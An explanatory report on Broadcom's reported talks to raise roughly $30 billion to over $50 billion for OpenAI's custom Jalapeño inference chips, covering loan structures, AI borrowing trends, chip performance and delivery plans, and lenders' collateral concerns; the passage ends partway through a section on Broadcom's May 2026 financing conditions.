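# Broadcom's talks to arrange more than $50 billion in financing for OpenAI's custom chips

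## The companies, the chips and the kinds of debt involved

In October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Broadcom, an American chip designer, was trying to raise over $50 billion to pay for custom AI chips. Broadcom is developing the chips with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Broadcom had approached lenders including the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, and the talks were still at an early stage, according to Scott (2026) in *Broadcom (NASDAQ: AVGO), Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX Seek Tens Of Billions*.

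### The companies

Broadcom designs AI processors and the networking equipment that connects them. Other companies manufacture the chips, and a joint announcement that Apollo (2026) published in June lists "dependence on contract manufacturing" among the business risks. Broadcom also designs custom chips for Alphabet and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*.

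OpenAI, the customer, agreed in October 2025 to buy custom chips and networking equipment from Broadcom over several years (Fortune, 2025). The two companies said they would deploy 10 gigawatts of the equipment between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029.

Apollo and Blackstone would supply some of the money. Both invest on behalf of other people and institutions. Apollo managed about $1.03 trillion at the end of March 2026 and owns Athene, a retirement savings business. Blackstone manages over $1.3 trillion and lends to Broadcom's customers through its credit and insurance arm.

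Broadcom has already arranged financing for the chips of a fifth company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It did so initially with Apollo and Blackstone, through a programme called the AI XPV Platform. Those deals are the best available guide to how an OpenAI financing might work.

### Custom chips and gigawatts

Most AI developers run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia dominates the GPU market. GPUs can handle many kinds of AI work for a wide range of buyers. Broadcom sells an alternative that it calls an XPU, which IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips* describes as a semiconductor designed for a particular application.

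Custom chips appeal to OpenAI partly because they add to its supply. In 2025 GPU buyers had to plan months ahead with manufacturers, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to double the company's computing fleet within five months. OpenAI's stated reason is that customising the processor lets it build in what it has learned from its work on AI. In the June announcement, Broadcom promised the lowest cost and lowest power use, and therefore a lower cost per token (the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes). The announcement contains no figures to support this promise, which comes from the seller.

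OpenAI is still buying from other chipmakers. In the weeks before the Broadcom agreement, it announced a 6-gigawatt supply deal with AMD and a plan for Nvidia to provide systems with at least 10 gigawatts of capacity, RTÉ reported. Custom chips also have a drawback as collateral, because a processor designed for one developer's workload probably has few other buyers, while repossessed GPUs can be offered to a large market.

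All of these deals state capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of electrical power. RTÉ compares 10 GW to the needs of more than 8 million US households, or about 1.25 kilowatts per home. A count of chips would be less useful to a buyer, since processors from different makers and generations differ widely in speed and price. Electricity is also often the scarce resource. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to the expansion of AI as advances in models and chips.

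Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. About two-thirds of that, or some $27 billion, goes on computing equipment, and the rest on real estate and power infrastructure. A gigawatt does not measure computation, because a more efficient chip does more work with the same power.

### Who gets repaid first: a $100 example

Suppose a company buys $100 of chips with $70 borrowed from senior lenders at 6% a year and $30 from junior lenders at 11%. Each layer of debt is a tranche, with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment. Both groups of lenders have a lien, or legal claim, on the chips. The senior lenders hold the first lien and the junior lenders the second, so senior debt is also called "first-lien" debt and junior debt "second-lien" debt.

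While the company keeps paying, the order of repayment hardly matters. The senior lenders collect $4.20 a year in interest and the junior lenders $3.30. If the company stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them, and the senior lenders must be repaid in full before the junior lenders get anything.

| The chips sell for | Senior lenders recover (of $70) | Junior lenders recover (of $30) |
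|---|---|---|
| $100 | $70 | $30 |
| $80 | $70 | $10 |
| $60 | $60 | $0 |
| $40 | $40 | $0 |

Junior lenders start losing money as soon as the price drops below $100. Senior lenders lose nothing until it drops below $70.

That difference explains why junior lenders charge a higher interest rate. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year, and the chips would then sell for $60. Junior lenders would lose everything, so their expected loss is 5% a year. Senior lenders would lose $10 of their $70, or about 14%, so their expected loss is 5% of that, or about 0.7% a year. The junior rate has to be about 4.3 percentage points higher for the two loans to have the same expected return. Most junior lenders will want a still higher rate because they risk losing everything.

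The owners usually also put in some money of their own, called equity, and they lose it before the junior lenders lose anything.

Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade debt by how likely they think it is to be repaid. Debt rated BBB− or higher on S&P's scale is investment grade, and anything lower is called high-yield or junk. Regulations and internal rules steer many insurers and pension funds towards investment-grade debt, so borrowers with that rating can draw on far more money, at lower rates.

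One way to do this is a backstop, a promise by a stronger company to cover a defined part of what lenders are owed if the customer fails to pay. Suppose Broadcom promised to cover up to $15 of any shortfall for the senior lenders in the example. If the chips sold for $60, Broadcom would pay $10 and the senior lenders would lose nothing. If they sold for $40, Broadcom would pay $15 and the senior lenders would still be $15 short. The backstop shifts part of the loss to Broadcom without changing the total. In the $35 billion Anthropic deal of June 2026, a Broadcom backstop allowed the senior tranches to get investment-grade ratings, which reduced the cost of borrowing, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg reporting.

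### Who borrows, and who lends

The borrower in such a deal can be a special purpose vehicle rather than the AI developer. The vehicle is a separate company that exists only to borrow money, own the chips and lease them to the developer. It repays its lenders from the developer's lease payments. Techzine's *Broadcom is working on an AI financing package* reports that Anthropic leases the chips in the June deal.

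For the developer, a lease replaces one large purchase with several years of smaller payments. Most of the debt stays off the developer's balance sheet, but it is still obliged to pay. For this reason, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, calls similar arrangements among large technology companies "shadow borrowing".

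One way a vehicle can raise money is through private credit, which is lending by investment firms and insurers outside the public bond markets. In *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) write that the lender usually negotiates directly with the borrower, tailors the terms and holds the loan until it falls due. This suits projects with awkward risks, such as a data centre that may have to wait for its power connection. Private credit loans have traditionally been small or medium-sized, and Aldasoro and colleagues put the average loan to an AI-related company at $169 million. The June deal for Anthropic was about 200 times that. While it was still under negotiation, Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) said it would be one of the largest private credit deals ever.

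Banks can also make the loan and then sell most of it, which is called syndication. In the example, a bank might lend the whole $70, keep $10 and sell the remaining $60 in pieces to funds, insurers and other banks. It earns fees for arranging the deal and limits its exposure. If other lenders don't want the pieces at the price the bank expected, it has to sell at a discount or keep a much larger loan than it planned.

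### From cash to borrowed money

Until recently, the biggest buyers of AI hardware paid for servers and chips mostly with cash from their businesses. These hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres, chiefly Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) carried substantially less debt than other American companies.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five companies' combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment) at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The projection for 2026 is over $800 billion, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in after running costs and before investing) for the first time. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper with data only to early 2026 found that data centre builders' investment nearly matched their operating cash flow, according to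 EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). That roughly fits Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for the full year.

Companies short of cash can sell new shares instead of borrowing. Aldasoro and colleagues say this looked unattractive in early 2026 because AI share prices were volatile, companies had only short periods in which to sell stock on good terms, and new shares dilute existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which the equipment earns money. They also argue that debt matches the long economic life of data centres, though this seems more convincing for the buildings than for the chips inside them. Van Nieuwerburgh lists technological obsolescence and uncertain residual values among the risks for investors in these financing structures.

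Hyperscalers issued just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, by the BIS's count. The Bank of England expects the 2026 total to exceed $305 billion, more than double the year before and around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The US Federal Reserve uses a wider definition, covering all debt tied to advanced computing, and counted more than $680 billion issued in 2026 by October, against $130 billion in the whole of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. On that definition, the sector accounts for about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies. The 8% and 31% figures differ largely because the two central banks counted different things.

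Using their own method, Bank of America's analysts reached a similar total of $1.374 trillion in AI-related debt issued between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and September 2026, the Chinese financial site JRJ reported in *AI基建融资潮再添一例* (2026). Nearly half of that debt, $635 billion, was issued in 2026.

Besides bonds and loans, the Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of commitments that seven large technology companies, including Broadcom, do not report as debt. These include leases that have not started, contracts to pay for capacity whether or not the buyer uses it, and guarantees of equipment's future value. The figure is a maximum that does not discount payments due years from now, and the Federal Reserve warns against comparing it directly with debt. It says such commitments let companies with strong credit support projects with weaker credit without immediately affecting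 their own balance sheets.

The St. Louis paper found that chipmakers, unlike data centre builders, were still paying for their expansion out of internal funds. Broadcom and OpenAI fit that pattern fairly well. OpenAI had already signed deals for chips and data centres worth well over $1 trillion by the time it reached its agreement with Broadcom in October 2025, which helps explain why Broadcom would help find the money.

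How it would do so for OpenAI is less clear, because nobody has published the terms. Scott's October 2026 account mentions a separate company that would buy and lease out chips, but as part of different talks, between Oracle and its possible lenders. The expectation that OpenAI's chips would also be financed through a separate vehicle, with several tranches and a Broadcom backstop, is inferred from the Anthropic deals.

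## What the October 2026 reports said, and what has followed

OpenAI and Broadcom gave no financial details when they announced their partnership in October 2025, and it was unclear how OpenAI would pay for the chips, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* (2025). Financing was still a problem in May 2026, Gardizy reported in *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*. According to JRJ, Broadcom said in June that the AI XPV Platform would help both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the platform's first $35 billion went to Anthropic.

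In October, two news organisations reported within a day of each other that Broadcom was looking for financing for OpenAI's chips, but they gave very different amounts.

### The Journal's report: more than $50 billion

The *Wall Street Journal* published first, on the afternoon of 7 October in New York. The Chinese newswire 财联社 carried the main points at 5:33 a.m. Beijing time on 8 October, in *博通为OpenAI定制芯片研发寻求逾500亿美元融资* (2026).

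According to Scott's account of the Journal's story, Broadcom had been working on the financing for some weeks, and the final size could still change. The money could pay for several gigawatts of OpenAI's chips. One person told the Journal that the deal might close before the end of 2026. 财联社 is more cautious, giving the end of the year as the earliest likely date. The timetable appears to rest on a single anonymous source.

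Some of the coverage is unclear about what the money is for. Scott describes financing "for a custom AI chip" that Broadcom is developing, and 财联社's headline refers to research and development. But Bloomberg's sources spoke of helping OpenAI buy the chips, and the deal is described in gigawatts, which measure computing capacity rather than research spending. The same confusion arose in May, when Bloomberg wrote that a $35 billion financing would help Broadcom fund the development of AI chips, but the money turned out to be for Anthropic's computing capacity.

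According to 财联社, OpenAI's internal name for the chip project is Nexus. The first generation is Jalapeño, which OpenAI unveiled in June, and the second is codenamed Serrano. No report says which generation the loan would cover. OpenAI plans to install its first Jalapeño chips late in 2026 and many more in 2027, so a loan for several gigawatts would probably pay mostly for chips that do not exist yet.

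Broadcom's shares slipped about 0.2% after the market closed, to roughly $375.70. Investors may have reacted so little because they had known since June that OpenAI was on the platform's list.

### Bloomberg's report: about $30 billion

Bloomberg's own story followed within hours. *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*, by 龙, a reporter at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes it in detail. Bloomberg's sources said Broadcom had held preliminary discussions, but no formal process had begun and the plans could change. The early talks suggested that the two companies might seek about $30 billion of debt.

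The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (البيان) relays the same points in Arabic in *«برودكوم» تبحث تمويلاً يتجاوز 50 مليار دولار لرقائق «أوبن إيه آي»* (2026), and treats Bloomberg's story as separate from the Journal's. The two accounts agree closely, so they are probably a fair guide to what Bloomberg published, but they can't show whether Bloomberg's sources were right.

| | *Wall Street Journal* | Bloomberg |
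|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than $50 billion | About $30 billion |
| Description of the money | Financing | Debt |
| Stage | Early talks, after some weeks of work | Preliminary talks, no formal process |
| Timetable | Possibly before the end of 2026 | Unclear |

Other outlets quickly repeated the $50 billion figure, which can make it look better supported than it is. Wallstreetcn's news flash, *报道：博通正设法为OpenAI所需的芯片安排超过500亿美元融资*, credits the Journal. JRJ credits only "foreign media", but parts of its article closely match the wording of Bloomberg's later story, so it probably drew on an early Bloomberg item that repeated the Journal's number. Bloomberg's reporters then consulted their own sources and reported $30 billion. Each figure therefore comes from a single news organisation, and neither has been independently confirmed.

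Broadcom, OpenAI and Blackstone declined to comment to Bloomberg, according to 龙, who does not mention a response from Apollo. We can infer little from this. Broadcom, Anthropic, Apollo and Blackstone also declined to comment in August on reports of a second financing for Anthropic, The Next Web reported, and Broadcom agreed to that deal about two months later.

### Why the figures may differ

Neither news organisation has publicly explained the gap, so every explanation here is an inference.

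A similar gap appeared in coverage of the August talks, when Bloomberg reported that Broadcom wanted to borrow for Anthropic and "other companies". The Next Web's headline put the amount at more than $60 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026), based on the same Bloomberg story, put it at up to $100 billion. Both were reasonable summaries, because the senior debt alone came to between $60 billion and $70 billion and the whole package could have reached $100 billion.

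The October figures may differ because the Journal's was for "financing", which can include equity or a contribution from OpenAI or Broadcom, while Bloomberg's was for debt. But for both to be right, more than $20 billion of the package, or over 40% of it, would have to come from something other than debt. By contrast, the reported parts of the $60 billion Anthropic deal that went to lenders around the start of October were all debt, with $42 billion senior and $18 billion junior.

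Alternatively, the $30 billion could be the senior debt alone, though neither account of Bloomberg's story describes it that way. Senior debt made up 70% of the Anthropic package. At that ratio, $30 billion in senior debt would imply a total of about $43 billion, which is closer to the Journal's figure but still below it.

More likely, Bloomberg's sources were talking about a first phase and the Journal's about a longer programme. The $35 billion June deal for Anthropic was supposed to add one gigawatt of capacity, according to The Standard's *Broadcom in talks to raise more than US60 bln in debt*. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the computing equipment in a one-gigawatt campus costs about $27 billion. At either price, $30 billion would buy roughly one gigawatt, which is a natural size for a first phase.

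The Journal's own numbers are harder to reconcile with each other. At $27 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt, $50 billion buys between 1.4 and 1.9 gigawatts, while three gigawatts would cost between $81 billion and $105 billion. The $50 billion figure is therefore consistent with "several gigawatts" only if OpenAI's chips are much cheaper than these comparisons suggest, if the loan covers only part of the price, or if the final amount is well above $50 billion, which is possible because the Journal reported more than $50 billion.

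The two sets of sources may also have disagreed. Someone at Broadcom may have been thinking of the largest sum the company hoped to raise, and a lender of the sum it expected. No formal process was under way, so there may have been no agreed figure to leak.

The OpenAI financing may also have come out of the August talks. SiliconANGLE suggested at the time that the unnamed "other companies" might include OpenAI. Anthropic's deal came to $63 billion, $37 billion less than the $100 billion maximum. That difference is not far from the $30 billion Bloomberg reported, so Broadcom may have split one large financing into two. This is a guess based on subtraction, and the August package could just as easily have shrunk.

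Early reports of the size of Broadcom's two previous financings varied in accuracy. Bloomberg reported $35 billion in May, and the deal in June was for that amount. The figures reported in August ranged from just over $60 billion to $100 billion, and the final deal was near the bottom of that range. For OpenAI, it seems safest to say that Broadcom has discussed raising between about $30 billion and more than $50 billion, and that neither figure is firm.

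### The missing terms

No account of either report gives the interest rate, the repayment deadline, the borrower's name or the terms of any Broadcom guarantee. Nor does any specify how much OpenAI would contribute, or whether the money would come through the AI XPV Platform or a separate arrangement. البيان describes the amount, structure and closing date as unsettled.

These missing details matter more than the difference between $30 billion and $50 billion. Each percentage point of interest on a $50 billion loan costs $500 million a year. Annual interest would be $3 billion at 6%, the senior rate in the earlier $100 example, and $5.5 billion at the junior rate of 11%. Those rates are only illustrations, but they show that the headline amount is a poor guide to what the chips would cost OpenAI. Without knowing who would borrow and who would guarantee the debt, no one can say who would lose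 money if OpenAI stopped paying.

The lack of detail probably reflects how early the talks were. When the second Anthropic financing became public in August, the reports already described a special purpose vehicle that would issue the debt, as The Standard noted, and gave a size for the senior layer. The October reports on OpenAI had no comparable details. The sources may have been more discreet this time, but Bloomberg's statement that no formal process had begun also suggests the talks were at an early stage.

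### The status in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the OpenAI financing has launched, closed or collapsed. The latest substantial news about it is from October.

In late October, Broadcom did agree to a separate, larger financing of $63 billion with Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд* (2026). That money is for AI chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, not OpenAI.

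The two Anthropic deals give a rough idea of how long the OpenAI one might take.

| Financing | First report of talks | Agreement | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $35 billion | 8 May | June | About 3 to 8 weeks |
| Anthropic, $63 billion | 20 August | Late October | Nearly 10 weeks |
| OpenAI | 7 October | None reported by 5 December | More than 8 weeks so far |

Counting from the first report, the OpenAI talks have already lasted longer than the first Anthropic deal took, but not yet as long as the second. That does not suggest they have failed, particularly as they seem to have become public at an earlier stage.

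Finishing by the end of the year now looks difficult, though. In the second Anthropic deal, about six weeks passed between the first report and the start of the formal process, when banks began inviting other lenders to take part. Reaching agreement took almost four more weeks. If Broadcom began a similar process for OpenAI on 5 December and moved at the same speed, it would finish around New Year, and the holidays could delay it.

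A smaller deal could move faster and more quietly, because Apollo and Blackstone could make it as a private loan. The lack of a reported launch is therefore weaker evidence of delay than it would be for a syndicated loan. A $30 billion financing would be slightly smaller than the one Apollo led in June, while one of more than $50 billion would probably need more lenders.

Oracle and SpaceX were also asking lenders for large sums for chips in the same week of October. Oracle wanted to finish its deal in 2026, while SpaceX's was reportedly unlikely to close before 2027.

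The next scheduled news will come on 9 December, when Broadcom publishes results for its fiscal fourth quarter and full year after the US market closes, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). The quarter ended around 1 November, so its balance sheet would not include a financing that Broadcom signed later that month. Analysts may still ask executives about OpenAI, and Broadcom would find it hard to avoid discussing any new guarantee large enough to matter to shareholders.

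## The OpenAI chips the money would buy, and what they cost

How many gigawatts of OpenAI's chips $30 billion or $50 billion would buy depends on the cost per gigawatt. Published figures imply a cost of about $14 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt. They vary partly because they cover different equipment.

### From the 2025 agreement to Jalapeño

When OpenAI and Broadcom announced the 10-gigawatt programme in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said they already had agreements to develop and supply the chips. But they had signed only a term sheet for installing racks of them. A term sheet summarises a deal's main terms and usually comes before a full contract.

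The Broadcom agreement also had no investment or stock component, according to Fortune. By contrast, Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and AMD had given OpenAI an option to buy a stake in AMD, Reuters reported.

By June 2026, Broadcom had a contractual commitment with OpenAI to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027 and a broader commitment for the full 10 GW, according to an account of its earnings call that month by the small news site PureSource News. Lenders would presumably put more weight on the 1.3 GW than on the rest.

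The companies unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June. It handles inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. OpenAI still relies on Nvidia, especially for training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

OpenAI designed the chip's architecture around its own models and the software that runs them. Broadcom turned the design into a circuit layout that a factory can manufacture from, and it supplies the Tomahawk switches that connect the chips. Celestica, based in Toronto, works on the circuit boards and racks. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

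*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the finished system. One rack holds 128 chips, and a second holds the ordinary processors that send them work. Each pair of racks draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could run about 6,250 pairs, or 800,000 chips. The real number would be lower because cooling also takes power.

### Why inference suits a specialised chip

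A language model answers a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the reply one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory again for every token. How fast the memory can deliver data usually limits this second phase, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity can sit idle.

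Jalapeño has about 232 gigabytes of memory and can read 15.4 terabytes a second, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Reading the full memory once therefore takes about 15 milliseconds. If a chip had to do that for every token, it could give a single user at most 66 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic was. Spreading the model over many chips raises that limit, but the chips then lose time exchanging data.

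A GPU also has to handle graphics and scientific simulation. During inference, it moves data through memory and computing stages designed for a wider range of tasks, which wastes power and chip area (Hertz, 2026, *Meet Jalapeño*). OpenAI could leave out much of that general-purpose hardware. In Jalapeño, each group of computing cores has its own slice of memory nearby, which holds its share of the model's weights and of the conversation so far. Moving data takes power, so moving it a shorter distance lets the chip generate more tokens with the same electricity.

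Jalapeño trades flexibility for this efficiency. It is only for running models, whereas Nvidia's Rubin chips can both train and run them, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (Deutscher, 2026).

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI (2026) says its chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. It believes this is the fastest development of any custom chip of its kind. The nine months exclude earlier work, because OpenAI starts counting when engineers began writing the detailed code that describes the circuits. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, which they still consider extremely fast.

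At first, in June, OpenAI said only that performance per watt would be "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". It gave no figures, named no rival chip and was still measuring the final performance.

OpenAI published performance figures on 25 August in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The company ran three models with public weights, its own GPT-OSS and the Chinese-developed DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. On GPT-OSS, it processed 85,448 tokens a second per kilowatt, compared with 44,960 for the GB200.

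In that comparison, OpenAI used each chip's published power rating rather than its measured power use. The ratings are 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips. Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in the tests, but the Nvidia chips may also draw less than their ratings. Chip ratings also leave out the power used by the rest of the system. Shan and colleagues made a separate comparison using all the electricity a site would need, and Jalapeño still came out ahead.

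Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the answers to a set of maths problems were as accurate as those from Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the tests used single requests of a fixed length. The group had seen no results for the long, multi-turn exchanges typical of AI agents, which put more strain on memory and software.

They also think Rubin, which was starting to reach customers in August, is a fairer comparison than the older Nvidia chips OpenAI used. Against the Rubin results that Nvidia published in July, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt but about the same number per dollar. The Rubin tests used a common shortcut that the Jalapeño tests did not, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño's cost per token should fall once OpenAI adds the shortcut, but nobody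 has measured by how much.

### The delivery schedule

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, gave the most detailed schedule on a 2 September earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The 2029 figure below is what would remain of the original 10 GW.

| Period | Planned capacity for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | First small installations |
| 2027 | 1.3 GW |
| 2028 | More than 5 GW |
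| 2029 | Up to about 3.7 GW |

Tan was referring to Broadcom's fiscal years, which end around the start of November. The 2028 total includes both Jalapeño and its successor. It would make OpenAI Broadcom's second-largest customer for custom chips, after Anthropic.

Tan told analysts that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño chips in the quarter that ended in early August. These were probably samples or small early batches, because Shan and colleagues wrote later that month that OpenAI would have only engineering samples for some time. Hertz reported that Tan has described late 2026 as a period of "small prototype development", with production growing in 2027 and reaching "full tilt" in the first half of 2028.

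Most of the 2027 output is due at the end of that year, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI's next target was 100 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 1.3 GW. It planned to collect reliability data with data centre operators through January. A revised version of Jalapeño, with roughly 25% better performance per watt, was already in the factory. In September the second-generation chip was close to tape-out and a third generation was in development.

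Data centre construction may be a tighter constraint than chip supply. Tan said Broadcom could ship significantly more than it had forecast, but wondered whether customers would install the chips on time. A data centre has to be built and connected to power before its chips can generate revenue, and interest on the debt could start earlier. One account of the October financing talks still gives 5 GW for 2028, so the forecast had apparently not been delayed by then.

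### How much capacity the money would buy

The only reported costs for OpenAI's chips come from coverage of the financing dispute in May. The first phase would cost about $18 billion, and all 10 GW could cost up to $180 billion "in chip production alone", according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*, which summarises reporting by The Information.

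Calculating a price per gigawatt requires the size of the first phase. Tech Jack Solutions, a minor technology site working from second-hand reports, puts it at 1.3 GW. That matches Broadcom's plan for 2027, so it is plausible to pair this figure with the first-phase cost, which implies about $13.8 billion per gigawatt. The whole programme works out at $18 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's June deal, at $35 billion for slightly more than 1 GW, was far more expensive per gigawatt.

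| Basis for the price | Cost per GW | $30 billion buys | $50 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first phase | $13.8 billion | 2.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| OpenAI's whole programme | $18 billion | 1.7 GW | 2.8 GW |
| Anthropic's June deal | Just under $35 billion | About 0.9 GW | About 1.4 GW |

The gap between the two OpenAI prices may not be real. The $180 billion total is exactly ten times $18 billion, so it may be the price of one gigawatt multiplied by ten. In that case, the first phase would be nearer 1 GW, and $18 billion per gigawatt would be the better figure. Alternatively, the later chips may cost more, since Broadcom expects each generation to carry more memory.

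Broadcom's revenue forecasts suggest a similar price. On the September call, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, divided the company's forecast AI revenue by the gigawatts its customers planned to install. The result was $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Rasgon said competitors had suggested about $40 billion per gigawatt for their own products. Tan replied that a custom chip costs less than half as much as a GPU.

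Rasgon's result is an average across several customers and is probably too low. Tan said the customers might not install all of the roughly 30 GW they had planned for 2027 and 2028, and Broadcom had already allowed for this in its revenue forecast of about $345 billion. If they installed only 20 GW, the average would be about $17 billion per gigawatt, close to the OpenAI prices.

It is less clear why Anthropic's deal cost so much more. It was for a different chip, Google's Ironwood, and Broadcom has not published a breakdown of the cost. Apollo's announcement mentions Broadcom's chips and networking, while Kirkland (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, refers more broadly to "compute infrastructure".

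Networking alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Shan and colleagues estimate that the network linking the chips accounts for only about 10% of the Jalapeño system's cost. The $35 billion may also cover complete servers and racks, a payment to Google for its share of the design, or cash set aside to pay interest before the equipment starts earning. These are guesses, but Van Nieuwerburgh's $27 billion estimate suggests that a figure below $20 billion leaves something out.

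In the October reports, the *Journal*'s "several gigawatts" fits a loan of $50 billion or more if the money pays only for chips. At the lower prices, chips for the 1.3 GW first phase should cost about $18 billion, which makes it less likely that Bloomberg's $30 billion was for that phase. But if the loan must cover complete systems, $30 billion for 1.3 GW comes to $23 billion per gigawatt, a plausible price. At Anthropic's price, 1.3 GW would cost up to $46 billion, not far below the *Journal*'s figure.

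At any of these prices, OpenAI would need to borrow again or find the rest of the money elsewhere. The 6.3 GW planned for 2027 and 2028 would cost between $87 billion and $113 billion at the two OpenAI prices, so a $50 billion loan would cover roughly half.

### Who else could use the chips

If OpenAI stopped paying, its lenders would need somebody else to buy or rent the chips. At the OpenAI prices, $50 billion would buy between two and three million chips if they were all Jalapeños. So far, OpenAI is the only company known to run its models on Jalapeño.

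OpenAI has not tried to create a wider market for its chips. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware work, said the company needed so many that it could not imagine when it could sell them to anyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). A month later, OpenAI left open a broader rollout but expected to be busy with Jalapeño for "a good long time", according to Roach's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* (2026). TechInsights calls Jalapeño "captive silicon", meaning a chip that a company makes for its own use.

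There is no technical reason why only OpenAI could use Jalapeño. The company says the chip can work with all large language models. The August tests support this, because DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 come from other companies and OpenAI did not design the chip with either in mind. Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño as a general inference chip and reject the idea that it suits only OpenAI's models.

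A new owner would still need software. Each new family of models requires its own kernels, the low-level programs that control how the chip carries out each operation. OpenAI's engineers tune these kernels, some of which are about 3,000 lines long, by hand or with the company's AI coding tools. With those tools, OpenAI took no more than two months to get the three public models running well. Another company might manage something similar, particularly as AI coding tools improve, but it would probably need OpenAI's documentation and software, and perhaps support from Broadcom. Lenders could ask for rights to all of this in the loan agreement, but it is not known whether they have.

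The rack design also limits who could buy the chips. They are installed in groups of 128, with cabling, switches and host racks that OpenAI and its partners designed for them, so a buyer could not easily install a few in its existing servers. The most likely buyer would be a cloud company that took over the racks in place, along with their power supply, and used them to run publicly available models. That could be a good business while electricity is scarce, because Jalapeño does a lot of computation per watt.

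Nobody knows what such a buyer would pay, because Jalapeño has no second-hand market and no record of how often it fails after a year or two of heavy use. In their first attempts at custom chips, Microsoft and Meta ran into delays or failed to match Nvidia's performance, according to media reports cited by Reuters. Jalapeño seems to have avoided the performance problem. But if its successors arrive on schedule, lenders could be trying to sell first-generation chips after OpenAI has moved on to the second or third generation. Nvidia's chips also age quickly, but many companies already have the software and staff to use them.

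The Anthropic deals are an imperfect guide to how lenders will treat OpenAI's chips. Broadcom delivered Ironwood chips in high volume to both Anthropic and Google last summer, so if Anthropic stopped paying, at least one other large company would already know how to use them. OpenAI's lenders would have no obvious alternative user unless Microsoft bought some of the chips, as Broadcom wanted for the first phase. They will probably lend less against each dollar of Jalapeño hardware, charge more, or rely more on someone's promise to pay.

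## Why lenders want a stronger company behind OpenAI

Broadcom itself has been wary of relying on OpenAI's credit. In the spring of 2026, it was willing to finance OpenAI's first chips only if Microsoft bought a large share of them.

### Broadcom's condition in May 2026

By May 2026 OpenAI was negotiating for Broadcom to finance the first phase of their chip programme, which covered 1.3 GW and would cost about $18 billion. Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips* attributes both numbers to The Information, the technology news site that broke the story, which cited an internal OpenAI memo and people familiar with the talks. This sourcing makes the resulting price of about $13.8 billion per gigawatt more reliable.

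An OpenAI executive told colleagues in an April memo that Broadcom would provide the money only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its data centres and rent them back to OpenAI, according to extracts in Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*.

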